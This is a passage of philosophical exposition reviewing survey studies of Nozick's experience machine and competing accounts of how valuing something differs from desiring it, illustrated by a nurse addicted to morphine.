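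This is a large change from the 16 per cent who accepted Nozick's offer, but Weijers had changed several things at once. The equal split between machine and reality was the feature aimed most directly at status quo bias, and its effect differed between runs. In a 2011 run, 60 per cent of 124 students chose the machine for Boris, who had lived half his life in one, and 48 per cent of 93 chose it for a stranger without that history. In the 2012 run, the split made almost no difference. Much of the change therefore seems to come from other parts of the story, such as choosing for somebody else.

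Asking a respondent about a stranger keeps her attachment to her own life out of her answer, but it also keeps out most of her values. The sailor's mother might sincerely tell Boris to choose the machine, because she doesn't know what he cares about and has been asked only what is best for him. She could still refuse the forged letters herself. Someone can consistently think the machine is best for Boris and want something for herself that it can't provide. Philosophers who write about these surveys often treat a difference between answers for oneself and for a stranger as a bias, and it may be one if both answers are about welfare.

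### When both lives are equally happy

Rowland objects to the Boris story for a different reason. The machine offers Boris far more pleasure, so a student could choose it for him while believing that contact with reality is also good in itself, as long as she thinks the extra pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's results fit this view, since many more people chose to stay in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco.

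To test this, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. This time 73 of them, or 90 per cent, chose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

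Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. Buscicchi thinks this omission severely undermines the study. Rowland replies that the written explanations make up for it, because only one of the 73 said it made no difference and most said reality matters in itself.

A harder problem would remain even with a third box. Most people are not certain that hedonism is true, and if reality costs nothing, they may as well choose it in case it matters. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, discuss this difficulty, and Geist (2024), in *Is The Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?*, sets it out as a calculation. Let *x* be the value of the experiences, which are the same in both lives. Let *p* be the probability that only experiences matter, and let *y* be the value that living in reality adds if they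 are not all that matters. Then:

value of the machine life = *x*

expected value of the real life = *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*

Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that only experiences matter, and *y* is 10. The real life is then worth 0.5 more to her, so she should choose it even though she is almost a convinced hedonist. Rowland's 90 per cent therefore doesn't measure how strongly people care about reality. Nozick's original question is a better measure of this, because anyone who refuses the machine gives up a good deal of pleasure.

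### Distrust of the device

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found in *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study* that 29 per cent of people accepted a short version of Nozick's machine, but 53 per cent accepted an *experience pill* that would give them pleasant experiences without the tank and electrodes. This suggests that some people refuse the machine because they dislike the apparatus.

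However, Buscicchi points out that replacing the machine with a pill changes more than the device. Someone who takes the pill still sees the world around her and talks to real friends, although she may feel happier than her circumstances warrant. She has to decide whether her feelings should fit her situation, but she doesn't have to give that situation up. A cleaner test would use a pill that produced the same illusory life as the machine.

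Hindriks and Douven also offered people a pill that would improve their overall functioning, and 89 per cent accepted it. People are evidently willing to change themselves artificially when it helps them live in the real world. A general dislike of change would not easily explain their refusal of the machine, though a pill is also much more familiar than a tank.

Distrust of a device and attachment to the status quo may partly overlap. Smiley and Fisher (2022) described unfamiliar technologies to people and varied their stated age. People rated a technology more favourably when it was said to predate their birth. Making the experience machine seem more familiar may therefore weaken both motives without showing which one led people to refuse.

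Kelly Inglis (2021) removed the simulated world from the thought experiment. She asked participants at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being attached to a machine that gives constant pleasure, something like a permanent heroin high, and then asked whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Only 5.3 per cent said yes. Buscicchi suspects that boredom, disgust or moral concern about everyone being plugged in affected the answers. The machine also offers no experience of friendship or discovery, so someone could reject it and still think that such experiences would be enough.

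### Duties and other people

Guido Löhr (2019), in *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense*, tested whether philosophers are better than laypeople at setting irrelevant considerations aside. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions of the thought experiment. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople gave reasons that ignored the terms of the thought experiment or added to them.

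One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son". Löhr counted this kind of answer as a failure of imagination, since the question was about the person's own good and the instructions said to disregard dependents. That is reasonable in a study of welfare, but the answer bears directly on the experience premise, because this philosopher cares about two people and not just about the experience of being with them. Telling participants to ignore their families removes a moral complication, but it may also remove the values that the machine is least able to satisfy.

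In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers tried to separate these attachments from a preference for reality in general. He asked Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk whether they should accept a permanent place in a hypothetical machine, where life would be vastly more enjoyable than normal and free of illness. Each machine held one person, who would meet only improved copies of the people they loved. Of 140 participants, 42 per cent said they should accept. Weijers gave another 101 people the same scenario but added that all their family and friends had already gone into their own machines and could no longer be contacted. In this group, 68 per cent said they should accept.

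He concluded that reality isn't worth much to people without their families, and the size of the change supports him. But it doesn't show that copies are just as good. In the second story, staying in reality wouldn't reunite anyone with their real family, so a woman who values her actual husband's company can't have it either way and may accept the copy as a consolation. With the added detail, she also loses most of the life she was used to and learns that everyone she trusts has accepted the offer, so several motives change at once.

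### What a poll can prove

According to Weijers and Nicholls, the case against hedonism depends on the claims that the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, and that the best explanation is that reality matters to them in itself. Weijers and Nicholls think the surveys refute both claims. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes hedonists who similarly use the results to argue that there is no widespread intuition against the machine.

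One counterexample is enough to refute the experience premise, so a survey could defend it only by showing that every refusal to enter the machine came from something other than a value about the world. None of these experiments shows that. Even when Weijers told people that everyone they loved had left for good, 32 per cent still chose reality.

The people who accept don't clearly support the premise either. Weijers found that those who had felt depressed during the past week were more likely to accept his 2018 offer, although he was testing many possible predictors and had not yet corrected for this. A depressed woman might plug in for relief, knowing that she would never make the scientific discovery she had hoped for. Her choice would show that she wanted relief more than the discovery, but her hope of making it would still be unfulfilled.

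The fact that a large minority would accept the machine shows that people differ, either in what they value or in how much of it they would give up for pleasure. It doesn't show that those who refuse are wrong about their own values. Even if 42 per cent of people would be content with copies of their friends, the other 58 per cent could still care about the originals.

A decisive study would have to ask about particular values, not whole lives. The experimenter could ask each person to name something she cares about outside her own mind, then offer her the kind of choice the sailor's mother had. She could have the thing without believing she had it, or believe she had it when she didn't. Both futures would come about by the same means, so that distrust of a device couldn't favour either. Half the participants would be told that the first future was already on its way, and the other half that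 the second was. Apart from whatever the person had named, other people's fates would have to be the same in both futures.

To avoid the freebie problem, the study would also need to make the real option less pleasurable by some amount *c*. On Geist's reasoning, someone should then choose reality only if (1 − *p*) × *y* is greater than *c*. The nearly convinced hedonist above would give up at most 0.5 units of pleasure for reality, so raising *c* in steps would distinguish her from someone who would give up a great deal. The study should also let participants say that they don't mind which future they get, and ask them separately what they would choose and what would be best for them.

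Even then, the answers would be about an imaginary choice. Smith's objection to all such surveys was that respondents can't take on the state of mind of someone who really faces the decision. Buscicchi thinks this may be an advantage, because people who are not frightened or excited can judge more carefully. That defence is reasonable if the aim is to find out what is good for people, but less convincing if it is to find out what they value, since strong feelings about losing something may be part of valuing it.

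## How does valuing something differ from wanting it?

A nurse is addicted to morphine, and most evenings she wants it badly enough to take it. She also wants not to want it, and when she thinks calmly about her life, she judges that sobriety is worth having. An AI that gave her whatever she was most strongly disposed to seek would give her morphine. She would have what she wanted, but most of us would say that she values sobriety and still doesn't have it.

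Cases like the nurse's are the main support for the reply that values are not desires. Anyone who gives this reply has to explain what valuing is, because she probably wants sobriety too, at least in the broad sense of being disposed to bring it about. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of valuing since 1971. They mostly agree that she values sobriety and not morphine, but they disagree about what about her makes this true.

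### Desires about desires

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt started the modern debate in 1971 with an article about free will. He distinguished *first-order desires*, which are desires to do things such as take a drug, from *second-order desires*, which are desires about one's own desires. His best-known example is an unwilling addict, who wants both to take a drug and to refrain. The addict wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him, but he always loses his struggle against the craving. Although the craving is as much his as any other desire, Frankfurt thought the addict could sensibly say that it moved him against his will.

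A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it and might even lock it away first. Frankfurt therefore used the term *second-order volition* for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. He called a creature with no such volitions a wanton. A wanton addict may feel both a craving for the drug and an aversion to it, and may plan cleverly to get it, but he doesn't care whether the craving or the aversion moves him to act.

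Other philosophers turned Frankfurt's theory of freedom into an account of valuing. As Sayre-McCord and Smith describe it in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, a person values the object of a desire if she wants that desire to lead her to act and has no still higher desire opposing that want. On this account, the nurse values sobriety because she wants to act on her desire to stay sober. A willing addict, who is delighted with his craving and would revive it if it faded, values the drug. Sayre-McCord and Smith note that Frankfurt later argued against explaining valuing this way.

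Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a second-order desire is just one more competing desire. The nurse craves morphine and has a weaker desire to refrain, and Frankfurt adds her desire that the weaker one determine what she does. But the nurse might not care which of her *second-order* desires prevailed, and adding a third order would only move the problem up a level.

Frankfurt anticipated this difficulty and argued that someone can identify with a desire so decisively that no question about higher orders remains. A man who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work needn't ask whether he also wants to want this. Watson thought that either this stops the series of higher-order desires arbitrarily, or the explanation rests entirely on the decisive commitment. In the second case, the commitment could just as well be to a course of action, such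 as staying sober, and the orders of desire become unnecessary.

In his later articles, Frankfurt gave more weight to being *wholehearted*. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, describes this change as a move from questions of responsibility towards an ideal of psychic health. The appeal to wholeheartedness deals with people who are divided about their higher-order desires, but not with someone whose higher-order desire is an unopposed whim. Suppose that, for no reason, a woman wants her dislike of the number seven to govern what she does, and she has never had second thoughts about it. She is wholehearted enough, but it would be strange to count avoiding sevens among her values.

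Sayre-McCord and Smith have a different complaint, which is that an alcoholic may sincerely want her desire to drink not to affect what she does, although the desire is a central part of who she is and she could disown it only by being disingenuous. They suggest that a belief or desire is someone's own if it is *robust*, that is, if it would survive experience, new information and reflection. The nurse's craving may be one of the most robust things about her. If so, the craving is hers even though she doesn't value what it is for, and we shouldn't expect to learn what a person values from a test of which desires are her own. Sayre-McCord and Smith don't claim to refute Frankfurt, and they allow that his theory may describe which desires a person *willingly* owns.

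### Judging that something is worth having

Watson's own account goes back to Plato. David Hume had held that reason tells us what is true and how to get what we already want, but not what to want. Watson explains the difference with some elementary decision theory, in which an agent ranks possible outcomes by giving each a number, and then chooses the action with the best expected result:

expected desirability of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its initial value)

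On Hume's view, we use reason only to estimate probabilities and calculate expected value. Plato thinks we also use it to judge how good each outcome would be, which gives us the initial values for that calculation. On his view, thinking something is good already moves us towards it. Hunger, anger and lust also move us, but they arise and persist regardless of what we judge to be good.

Watson gives two examples of wanting something without valuing it at all. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The mother sees no good in drowning the child, not even a small good outweighed by other considerations, so in the formula the drowning has no positive initial value for her.

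Such desires can last and be easy to understand. Watson contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One decides celibacy will give him the most fulfilling life, but thinks he is giving up something good. The other believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and doesn't think he is losing anything. Watson admits that even the second man might have to grant that sex would be pleasant, so we may rarely desire things we see nothing good in. More often, we see some good in a thing but want it more strongly than we value it.

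For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would describe, when calm and not deceiving herself, as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. These make up her *valuational system*, which, together with her beliefs about the facts, produces judgements about what to do, all things considered. Her *motivational system* is whatever moves her to act. The two systems must overlap a good deal. If the nurse were never in any circumstances inclined to stay sober, we would stop believing that she valued sobriety. But they can differ, as the nurse's do most evenings.

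On this account, the nurse values sobriety because she judges it worth having, and her wish to lose the craving follows from that judgement. Watson thinks Frankfurt got this order wrong. People usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing rather than which of their desires they want to act on, and they often come to value things they had not wanted before. The nurse may have felt no attraction to a sober life before she decided it would be better. Philosophers sometimes use "desire" in a *narrow* sense, to mean finding the thought of something appealing, and in that sense she might value sobriety before she desires it.

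Her craving gives her one kind of reason to take morphine, since going without it is miserable. But Watson points out that this is only a reason to get rid of the craving, which she could do by taking the drug or by some other means. (He suggests tranquillisers and cold showers for desires in general.) Her reason to be sober is different, because she wants sobriety itself and not relief from wanting it. Bertrand Russell's theory that a desire is for whatever ends the restlessness fits the craving fairly well but her regard for sobriety badly.

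Watson thought that people can value having an appetite as well as satisfying it. Many people value eating partly because they get hungry and enjoy food, and they would feel they had lost something if their hunger disappeared and tasteless capsules kept them nourished. He also thought that desires other than appetites can conflict with our values. Someone brought up to think divorce wicked may feel guilty about leaving a marriage long after she has stopped seeing any reason to stay. She expresses her guilt in moral language, but Watson attributed it to her upbringing rather than her values.

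This account has trouble with judgements that change with the craving. At nine in the evening, the nurse may sincerely say that a dose is the best thing for her, all things considered. Watson recognised that some desires temporarily colour a person's evaluations, and he concedes that this makes it difficult to identify what the person values. He answered that the nurse will reject the evening's judgement both before and after the craving, and will probably think she should guard against it, which is why he refers to a cool moment. This answer works for the nurse because she is calm for much of the day, but it works less well for someone whose craving never leaves her.

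### How a judgement can move anyone

Watson says that thinking something good is also a way of wanting it. Hume's followers deny this, because they think any belief could exist without any particular desire. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), a symposium of three papers, contains two responses to this problem.

In his paper, Michael Smith (who later co-wrote the article about the alcoholic) set out the problem as three claims that are each plausible but appear to be inconsistent. He stated them for moral judgements and then extended the problem to all judgements about which of our options are desirable. In the general form, they are:

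1. To judge that an option is desirable is to have a belief.
2. Anyone who judges an option desirable is necessarily, in some way, motivated to take it.
3. Motivation requires a desire.

If all three are true, having a certain belief necessarily involves having a certain desire, which Hume's followers say is impossible. In the moral case, R. M. Hare rejected the first claim, Philippa Foot the second, and John McDowell the third. Smith thought the second claim was especially hard to give up for judgements about what is desirable in general, because we deliberate in order to decide what to do. Deliberation would be pointless if someone could conclude that an option was desirable and then sensibly wonder why she should care.

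David Lewis held that "valuing is just desiring to desire" (quoted in Jahn and Beck 2023, *Do you believe in Deep Down?*). On this view, the nurse values sobriety because she wants to want it, and since she wants *not* to want morphine, she doesn't value it. Lewis's theory is simpler than Frankfurt's because it doesn't require her to want her desire for sobriety to be the one she acts on. But it wrongly implies that the doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving values the drug, since he wants to want it. A defender could reply that the doctor wants the craving only as a means to understanding his patients, and that valuing a thing requires wanting to want it for its own sake. Even with that condition, the theory would wrongly imply that a man values the drug if he is simply curious about the craving and wants to experience it for its own sake.

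Watson's objection to Frankfurt seems to apply to Lewis as well, since a desire to desire is still a desire. But Lewis was not trying to show that such desires have special authority. He distinguished *valuing*, which is an attitude, from *being a value*. According to the summary in the later reprint of his paper (Lewis 2009, *Dispositional theories of value*), something of the appropriate kind is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. People's actual second-order desires can therefore be mistaken. The nurse values her colleagues' admiration if she wants to want it, but it is not a value unless she and the rest of "us" would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis recognised that the definition depends on which conditions are ideal and who counts as "we".

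Smith kept the first claim, so for him valuing is a belief. Jahn and Beck quote a later article in which he says that valuing something is believing it valuable. To believe this is to believe that one has a normative reason, a consideration that really counts in favour of doing something. In his best-known version of the theory, this means believing that one would desire the thing if one were fully rational. The nurse values sobriety because she believes that she would want it if she were fully rational. This belief has to be about what she would want for herself as she is, since a fully rational version of her might not be addicted and would not need a clinic.

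This makes the three claims consistent, provided the second allows for irrationality. If the nurse believes she would want sobriety if she were fully rational, but doesn't want it at all, she is irrational by her own standards. Someone can hold this kind of belief without the matching desire, but anyone who does is to that extent irrational.

Michael Stocker had described people who seem to be counterexamples. Through illness, exhaustion or despair, someone can see all the good they could achieve and have no will to pursue it. Smith answered that anyone who judges an option desirable is either motivated to take it or irrational. He counted Stocker's people as irrational because despair interferes with a connection between judgment and motivation that would hold in a perfectly rational person. He added that the same conditions stop people from drawing obvious conclusions. "Irrational" doesn't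 imply blame here, since a man who can't follow a simple argument because of a fever is reasoning badly but isn't at fault.

Foot raised a harder problem for the moral case by comparing morality with etiquette. Her example is the rule that a letter written in the third person should be answered in the third person. Someone can know this rule and have no inclination to follow it without being irrational, because she recognises the norm but doesn't embrace it. Perhaps someone could recognise moral requirements in the same way. Smith replied that our reasons for believing an act is right are also reasons to be motivated to do it, and that we don't think the same about etiquette. His reply seems to work for sobriety too. Suppose the nurse believes a sober life is better because she would remember her evenings and could trust herself at work. If she takes these facts as grounds for her belief,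 she can hardly deny that they also give her a reason to want to be sober.

But Smith's account may still count too many things as values. A woman can believe that she has some reason to learn Latin, and even that she would want to learn it if she were perfectly rational, without caring about Latin. We would more naturally say that she thinks learning Latin is valuable than that she values it.

### Policies and emotions

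Michael Bratman thinks valuing something requires both a desire for it and a settled policy of treating that desire, when deciding what to do, as giving one an end that justifies action. Sayre-McCord and Smith consider this the most plausible development of Frankfurt's idea. Unlike a passing wish about one's desires, a policy organises a person's plans over months and years. The woman has no policy of counting Latin in favour of anything, so on Bratman's account she doesn't value it.

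Cases where judgement leaves several options open also support this account. Scanlon observes that he may have good reason to pursue any of several careers, and that choosing one affects what he has reason to do later. Suppose the nurse thought teaching and nursing equally worthwhile before her training. She chose nursing and has since arranged her life around it. She still judges teaching to be just as good, but nursing now matters to her in a way that teaching doesn't, and her judgement of their worth can't explain the difference.

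Sayre-McCord and Smith ask whether someone could have such a policy while believing that the desire gives her no reason. If she could, it is hard to see why the policy should matter much to what is truly hers. If she couldn't, they suspect this is because having the policy amounts to thinking that the desire does give her a reason. Bratman's account would then be close to the one he wanted to avoid, in which values are judgements.

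Suppose the hospital requires the nurse to follow a recovery programme, and she gets into the habit of treating sobriety as a reason to choose one plan over another, but privately thinks it isn't at all worthwhile. She seems to be complying with the programme rather than valuing sobriety. This suggests that valuing something requires some belief that it is worthwhile. But the choice between nursing and teaching suggests that such a belief is not always enough, so Bratman can accept that the belief is necessary and still say that the policy adds something.

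Samuel Scheffler thinks that accounts based on a single attitude leave out feelings. According to Jahn and Beck, he holds that valuing something involves at least four things:

- believing that it is good, valuable or worthy;
- being susceptible to a range of emotions about it, depending on the circumstances;
- being disposed to experience those emotions as appropriate;
- being disposed to treat certain considerations about it as reasons when deciding what to do.

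Scheffler calls the susceptibility to emotion *emotional vulnerability*. Someone who values a friendship is glad when it goes well, hurt by a betrayal, and sad when the friend moves away. If a man believes his friendship is valuable and counts it as a reason when he makes plans, but is unmoved when it ends, Scheffler would say that something is missing.

Scanlon describes a milder failure, in which a husband has no doubt that his wife's feelings are important, but they don't occur to him when he is making plans with other people. He knows this, so he always stops to ask how she would feel before he commits. His wife might appreciate the effort but still wish he didn't have to make it. He easily passes Watson's test, and perhaps Bratman's, but she could reasonably think he should value her feelings more fully. Scanlon adds that taking something to be a reason is never only a matter of conscious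 judgement, since it also shows in what a person notices and feels without thinking. Someone who thinks valuing is judgement could therefore say that the husband's judgement has not yet had all its normal effects.

If feelings are part of valuing, our description of the nurse is incomplete. It covers what she wants and judges, but not whether she is ashamed after a bad week or proud after a month without morphine. By Scheffler's standard, she values her sobriety if she has such feelings, thinks they are appropriate, and takes her sobriety into account when she makes decisions. If she feels nothing either way, she only believes that it is valuable.

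The most serious difficulty for Scheffler is that people who are depressed or grieving can lose nearly all of these emotions for months, yet many of them would say that they still value what they always did. He can answer that a person may remain susceptible to an emotion she doesn't currently feel, or that valuing comes in degrees. Whether these answers succeed depends on what it means to be susceptible to an emotion.

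The table applies each account to the nurse.

| Account | What she values, and why | When she would not value sobriety |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt's theory, extended to valuing | Sobriety, because she wants her desire for it to be the one that moves her | If she didn't mind which desire moved her |
| Watson | Sobriety, because in a cool moment she judges it part of a good life | If she saw nothing good in it, however much she wished the craving away |
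| Lewis | Sobriety, because she wants to want it | If she had no wish to want it, even if she thought it good |
| Smith | Sobriety, because she believes she would want it if fully rational | If she believed a fully rational person in her place would be indifferent |
| Bratman | Sobriety, if she wants it and has a settled policy of treating that desire as justifying what she does | If she wanted it but gave the desire no weight in her plans |
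| Scheffler | Sobriety, if she also cares how it goes and counts it as a reason | If she believed it valuable but was unmoved by success or relapse |

None of these accounts implies that she values morphine, although it is what she is most strongly disposed to pursue. But they have different implications if we change her story. Suppose that her mother's disapproval has left her longing to be the sort of woman who doesn't crave morphine, but that whenever she thinks about it she sees nothing wrong with her life as it is. She wants to want sobriety, so Lewis's formula, and probably the extension of Frankfurt's theory, implies that she values it. Watson would say that she has inherited a feeling she doesn't endorse. Watson seems right, because if she became convinced that the wish came only from her mother's opinion, she might reasonably try to get rid of the wish instead of the craving.

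Now suppose she judges sobriety worth having but has grown tired of fighting and no longer wishes her desires were different. Watson and Smith can still say she values sobriety, though Watson would expect sobriety to tempt her at least occasionally, and Smith would call her irrational if it never did. On Lewis's account, she has stopped valuing it. Most people would probably hesitate, and many might say she used to value sobriety more than she does now. That answer fits an account on which valuing has several parts, such as Scheffler's, better than one on which it depends on a single attitude.

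### Dispositions or something underneath

Jahn and Beck think that these accounts leave a more basic question unanswered, and they illustrate it with a couple called Barak and Abby. At first, Barak works hard to resolve tensions with Abby, shares in her joys and disappointments, and takes her needs seriously when he makes decisions. Then he has trouble at work, loses touch with his friends and develops health problems. He starts to forget what Abby needs. When they talk about it, he assures her that he still values their partnership. Eventually he becomes severely depressed and does almost nothing that a person who valued a partnership would do, but when asked, he still sincerely says that he values it.

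On what Jahn and Beck call the *surface-account*, valuing something consists in having enough of the characteristic dispositions to act, feel and deliberate. Barak has lost these dispositions, so on this account he no longer values the partnership. On the *layer-account*, valuing something consists in having an underlying mental state that represents it as valuable. This state normally causes the dispositions, which are evidence of valuing but not part of what it is. Barak's sincere statement is also evidence, so a defender of the layer-account can say that he still values the partnership and that his depression prevents the state from having its usual effects. Smith said much the same about Stocker's despairing people.

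One might object that Barak's depression only masks his dispositions, as packing a glass in foam masks its fragility without removing it. If a pill that cured his depression would bring back all his old concern for Abby, perhaps he never lost it. Jahn and Beck reply that Barak has lost the disposition to give weight to Abby's needs, though he may have kept a different one, the disposition to give weight to them *when not depressed*. They acknowledge that philosophers disagree about which dispositions matter for valuing. Scheffler faces the same choice because he says that valuing requires a susceptibility to emotions. If a numb man still counts as susceptible because he would feel the right emotions once he recovered, his numbness is no objection to Scheffler's account, but it becomes much harder to show that anyone has stopped valuing something.

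Jahn and Beck argue that philosophers have talked past each other because they ignored this distinction. Scheffler criticised accounts such as Smith's for omitting emotions, but Smith can agree that emotions matter and treat them as effects of valuing, as the layer-account does. Scheffler says only that valuing "involves" the four elements on his list, without saying whether they make up valuing or typically accompany it. Even the belief on his list could be a stored mental state or a further set of dispositions.

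Philosophers have an older dispute of the same kind about belief. A teacher says that girls and boys can be equally good at mathematics, but she regularly overestimates her male students and has to force herself to praise the girls. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to fit a pattern of dispositions closely enough, so she can partly believe what she says. His opponents, Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, hold that a belief is a stored representation and that she has two conflicting ones, one guiding what she says and the other guiding how she treats her students. Their account would explain more if true, but it assumes more about how her mind works.

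The nurse is like the teacher. When she is calm, she says that sobriety is worth having. She is ashamed when she fails, but most evenings she acts as if it meant little to her. On the surface-account, she may only partly value sobriety, and the degree depends on how much else in her life it affects. On the layer-account, she either has the relevant state or doesn't, and her sincere statement is good evidence that she does.

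Each verdict has a drawback. If what she says is nearly always enough, people can claim to value whatever they would like to be thought to value, which is why Schwitzgebel thinks his view encourages honest self-examination. But if only her dispositions count, we have to tell a depressed man that he has stopped valuing his partner, even though he may be in despair partly because he thinks he is failing her.

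Jahn and Beck don't choose between the two accounts, and they leave open that both may be right for different purposes. They think the choice depends partly on what we want the concept for, such as explaining behaviour by its mental causes or knowing how people will act when it matters. They also note that the choice may undermine itself. Someone might adopt the surface-account because she values self-examination, then examine herself honestly and find that she lacks the dispositions of a person who values it. An account that required both the mental state and the dispositions would still deny that the depressed Barak values his partnership, as the surface-account does, so it would not be a compromise.

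### Criticising one's own desires

Despite these disagreements, all the accounts allow a person to criticise her own desires by citing her values. A competing desire doesn't usually give her grounds for criticism. If the nurse wants both tea and coffee and chooses tea, she hasn't found fault with wanting coffee. When she says that she wants morphine but wishes she didn't, or that it isn't worth what she gives up for it, she is criticising her desire for it, not just reporting a conflicting desire.

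The accounts differ about what her complaint is. For Frankfurt and Lewis, it is a desire about the craving. For Watson, it is a judgement that what she craves isn't worth having, and for Smith, that she wouldn't want it if she were rational. On Bratman's account, she can point to a policy of giving the craving no weight, and on Scheffler's, she can add that she is ashamed of giving in and thinks she ought to be. Even the surface-account can include the complaint, since someone who values sobriety will tend to make it.

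Giving her the drug does not answer this criticism. An AI might supply morphine that was safe, never ran out and never affected her work. That would remove some of her reasons for wanting to stop, and she might stop minding the craving. But if she values sobriety for its own sake, each dose satisfies the craving but leaves her without what she values.

She can criticise her values too, though not all of them at once. Watson argues that a person can reject some of her ends and principles only from the standpoint of others she still accepts, and that someone who rejected them all would have no standpoint from which to judge anything. The nurse might use one value to correct another by deciding that she had made too much of sobriety because she was proud, and that being gentler with herself mattered more.

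Watson says that valuing and desiring differ in the source of the motivation, not its object. This distinction doesn't restrict what a person can value, so someone can value and crave the same thing, including a state of her own mind.

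## Does the difference between values and desires hold up?

A simple objection to the claim that values are not desires is that values motivate people, as desires do. The nurse's regard for sobriety disposes her to go to her clinic and keep away from the drug cupboard, so in the broad sense it is a desire too. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in the *Introduction* to *The Nature of Desire*, report that most philosophers since Hume have assumed that desires are essentially states of motivation, usually without defending the assumption in detail. If the assumption is right, a person's values are among her desires, and the most anyone can say is that only some desires are values.

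### Values as a subset of desires

Alan Goldman (2022), in *Desire versus judgment subjectivism about welfare*, holds a view of this kind, equating a person's values with her most central rational desires. He also thinks that a typical desire has several components, including an implicit judgement that the thing desired is good. If so, the judgement that Watson used to separate values from desires is already part of most desires. The nurse's craving would be an atypical case, in which the judgement opposes the other components, and Goldman would look for her values among her most central desires.

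It is hard to find a value that is not a desire in the broad sense. Suppose a woman values the fact that her grandparents were happy together. They died long ago, so she can't bring their happiness about. A defender of the subset view could answer that she still desires it in the broad sense, because she would have protected it if she could have and she keeps their letters. A similar answer seems available for any example, but only because the broad sense requires so little. In this sense, a soldier who obeys an order he hates wants to obey it just because he does so voluntarily. Saying that all values are desires then tells us little more about values than that people are disposed to act on them.

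The subset view still conflicts with the usual reply to the AI argument, which was that an AI could satisfy every desire a person has, in the broad sense, and leave her without what she values. If everything she values is also something she desires, an AI that fulfilled all her desires would also have fulfilled all her values, so the reply is false.

The reply sounds true because we imagine the AI fulfilling only some of the nurse's desires, probably the strongest. No AI could fulfil all of them, since she wants both to take morphine tonight and to spend tonight sober. A better version of the reply is that when a person's desires conflict, an AI that fulfils the strongest ones may leave her values unfulfilled. Someone who thinks values are a kind of desire can agree with this.

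### Wanting something that does not appeal

The reply is stronger if "desire" has its narrow sense, in which to desire something is to be attracted to it. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, gives the most detailed recent account of the two senses. A person wants something in a merely *behavioural* sense if she is disposed to do whatever she believes would bring it about. She is *genuinely attracted* to it if she finds it appealing and is at least somewhat enthusiastic about it. Many earlier philosophers drew roughly the same distinction, including David Lewis, who wrote of warm and cold desires.

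Heathwood takes his main example from Justin Gosling's book *Pleasure and Desire* (1969). A man has been working indoors all morning and longs to go for a walk. As he gets up, a note arrives from an acquaintance who is severely depressed and asks him to come round. He goes, with a sinking heart, and says afterwards that he didn't want to make the visit at all. Someone might object that he was free to go for a walk, so he must have wanted the visit more. Heathwood thinks they are both right, because the man is talking about what attracted him and the objector is talking about what the man was disposed to do.

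The two senses also differ in what makes a desire strong. In the behavioural sense, what a person wants most is whatever she would choose. Heathwood borrows the philosopher Fred Feldman's example of Lois, who is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she hears another visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by one. Lois agrees. She would pay more to avoid being eaten by a dinosaur than for almost anything else she wants that day, so her behavioural desire is very strong. But she knows it won't happen and can't summon any feeling about it, so in the narrow sense she has hardly any desire to avoid it.

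Heathwood asks which desires affect how well a person's life goes, and answers that only genuine attractions do. He describes a smoker who spends a month giving up cigarettes. Throughout the month the man doesn't smoke, which is what he most wants in the behavioural sense, but he would say the month was terrible. Heathwood agrees, because not smoking has no real appeal for the man and smoking has a great deal. His theory would probably also imply that the nurse could have a bad first month without morphine even if she valued every sober evening.

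All values therefore seem to be desires in the broad sense of "desire", but only some are in the narrow sense. The man in Gosling's example may value helping his friend without being attracted to it, while the sailor's mother both values her son's safety and finds the thought of it wonderful. Some things also attract us without being values, such as the last slice of a pizza.

So an AI could give someone everything she desired, in the narrow sense, and still leave some of her values unfulfilled. If it went only by what appealed to Gosling's man, it would send him out for his walk, and nobody would visit his friend. But an AI designed to consider more than what appeals to people could arrange for the friend to have company.

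### Desire as seeing something good

Some philosophers think the broad sense misdescribes desire altogether. Warren Quinn imagined a man in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and he sees nothing good about radios being on. In the broad sense, he desires to turn on radios. Lauria and Deonna report that Graham Oddie and Daniel Friedrich deny that he has this desire, because they think that to desire something is to be struck by its goodness.

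In Oddie's version, Kyoto *appears* good to a woman who longs to visit it. In Friedrich's, she represents being in Kyoto in a distinctive way, which she experiences as a need. If either is right, we can't distinguish valuing from desiring by saying that only valuing involves seeing something as good.

But Oddie and Friedrich both say the evaluation in a desire is not a judgement. Something can appear good to a person who doesn't believe it is good, just as a straight stick half in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Morphine may look good to the nurse every evening although she has concluded that it isn't worth having. On their view, she can still be torn, but between how good morphine looks to her and how good she thinks it is, rather than between wanting and judging.

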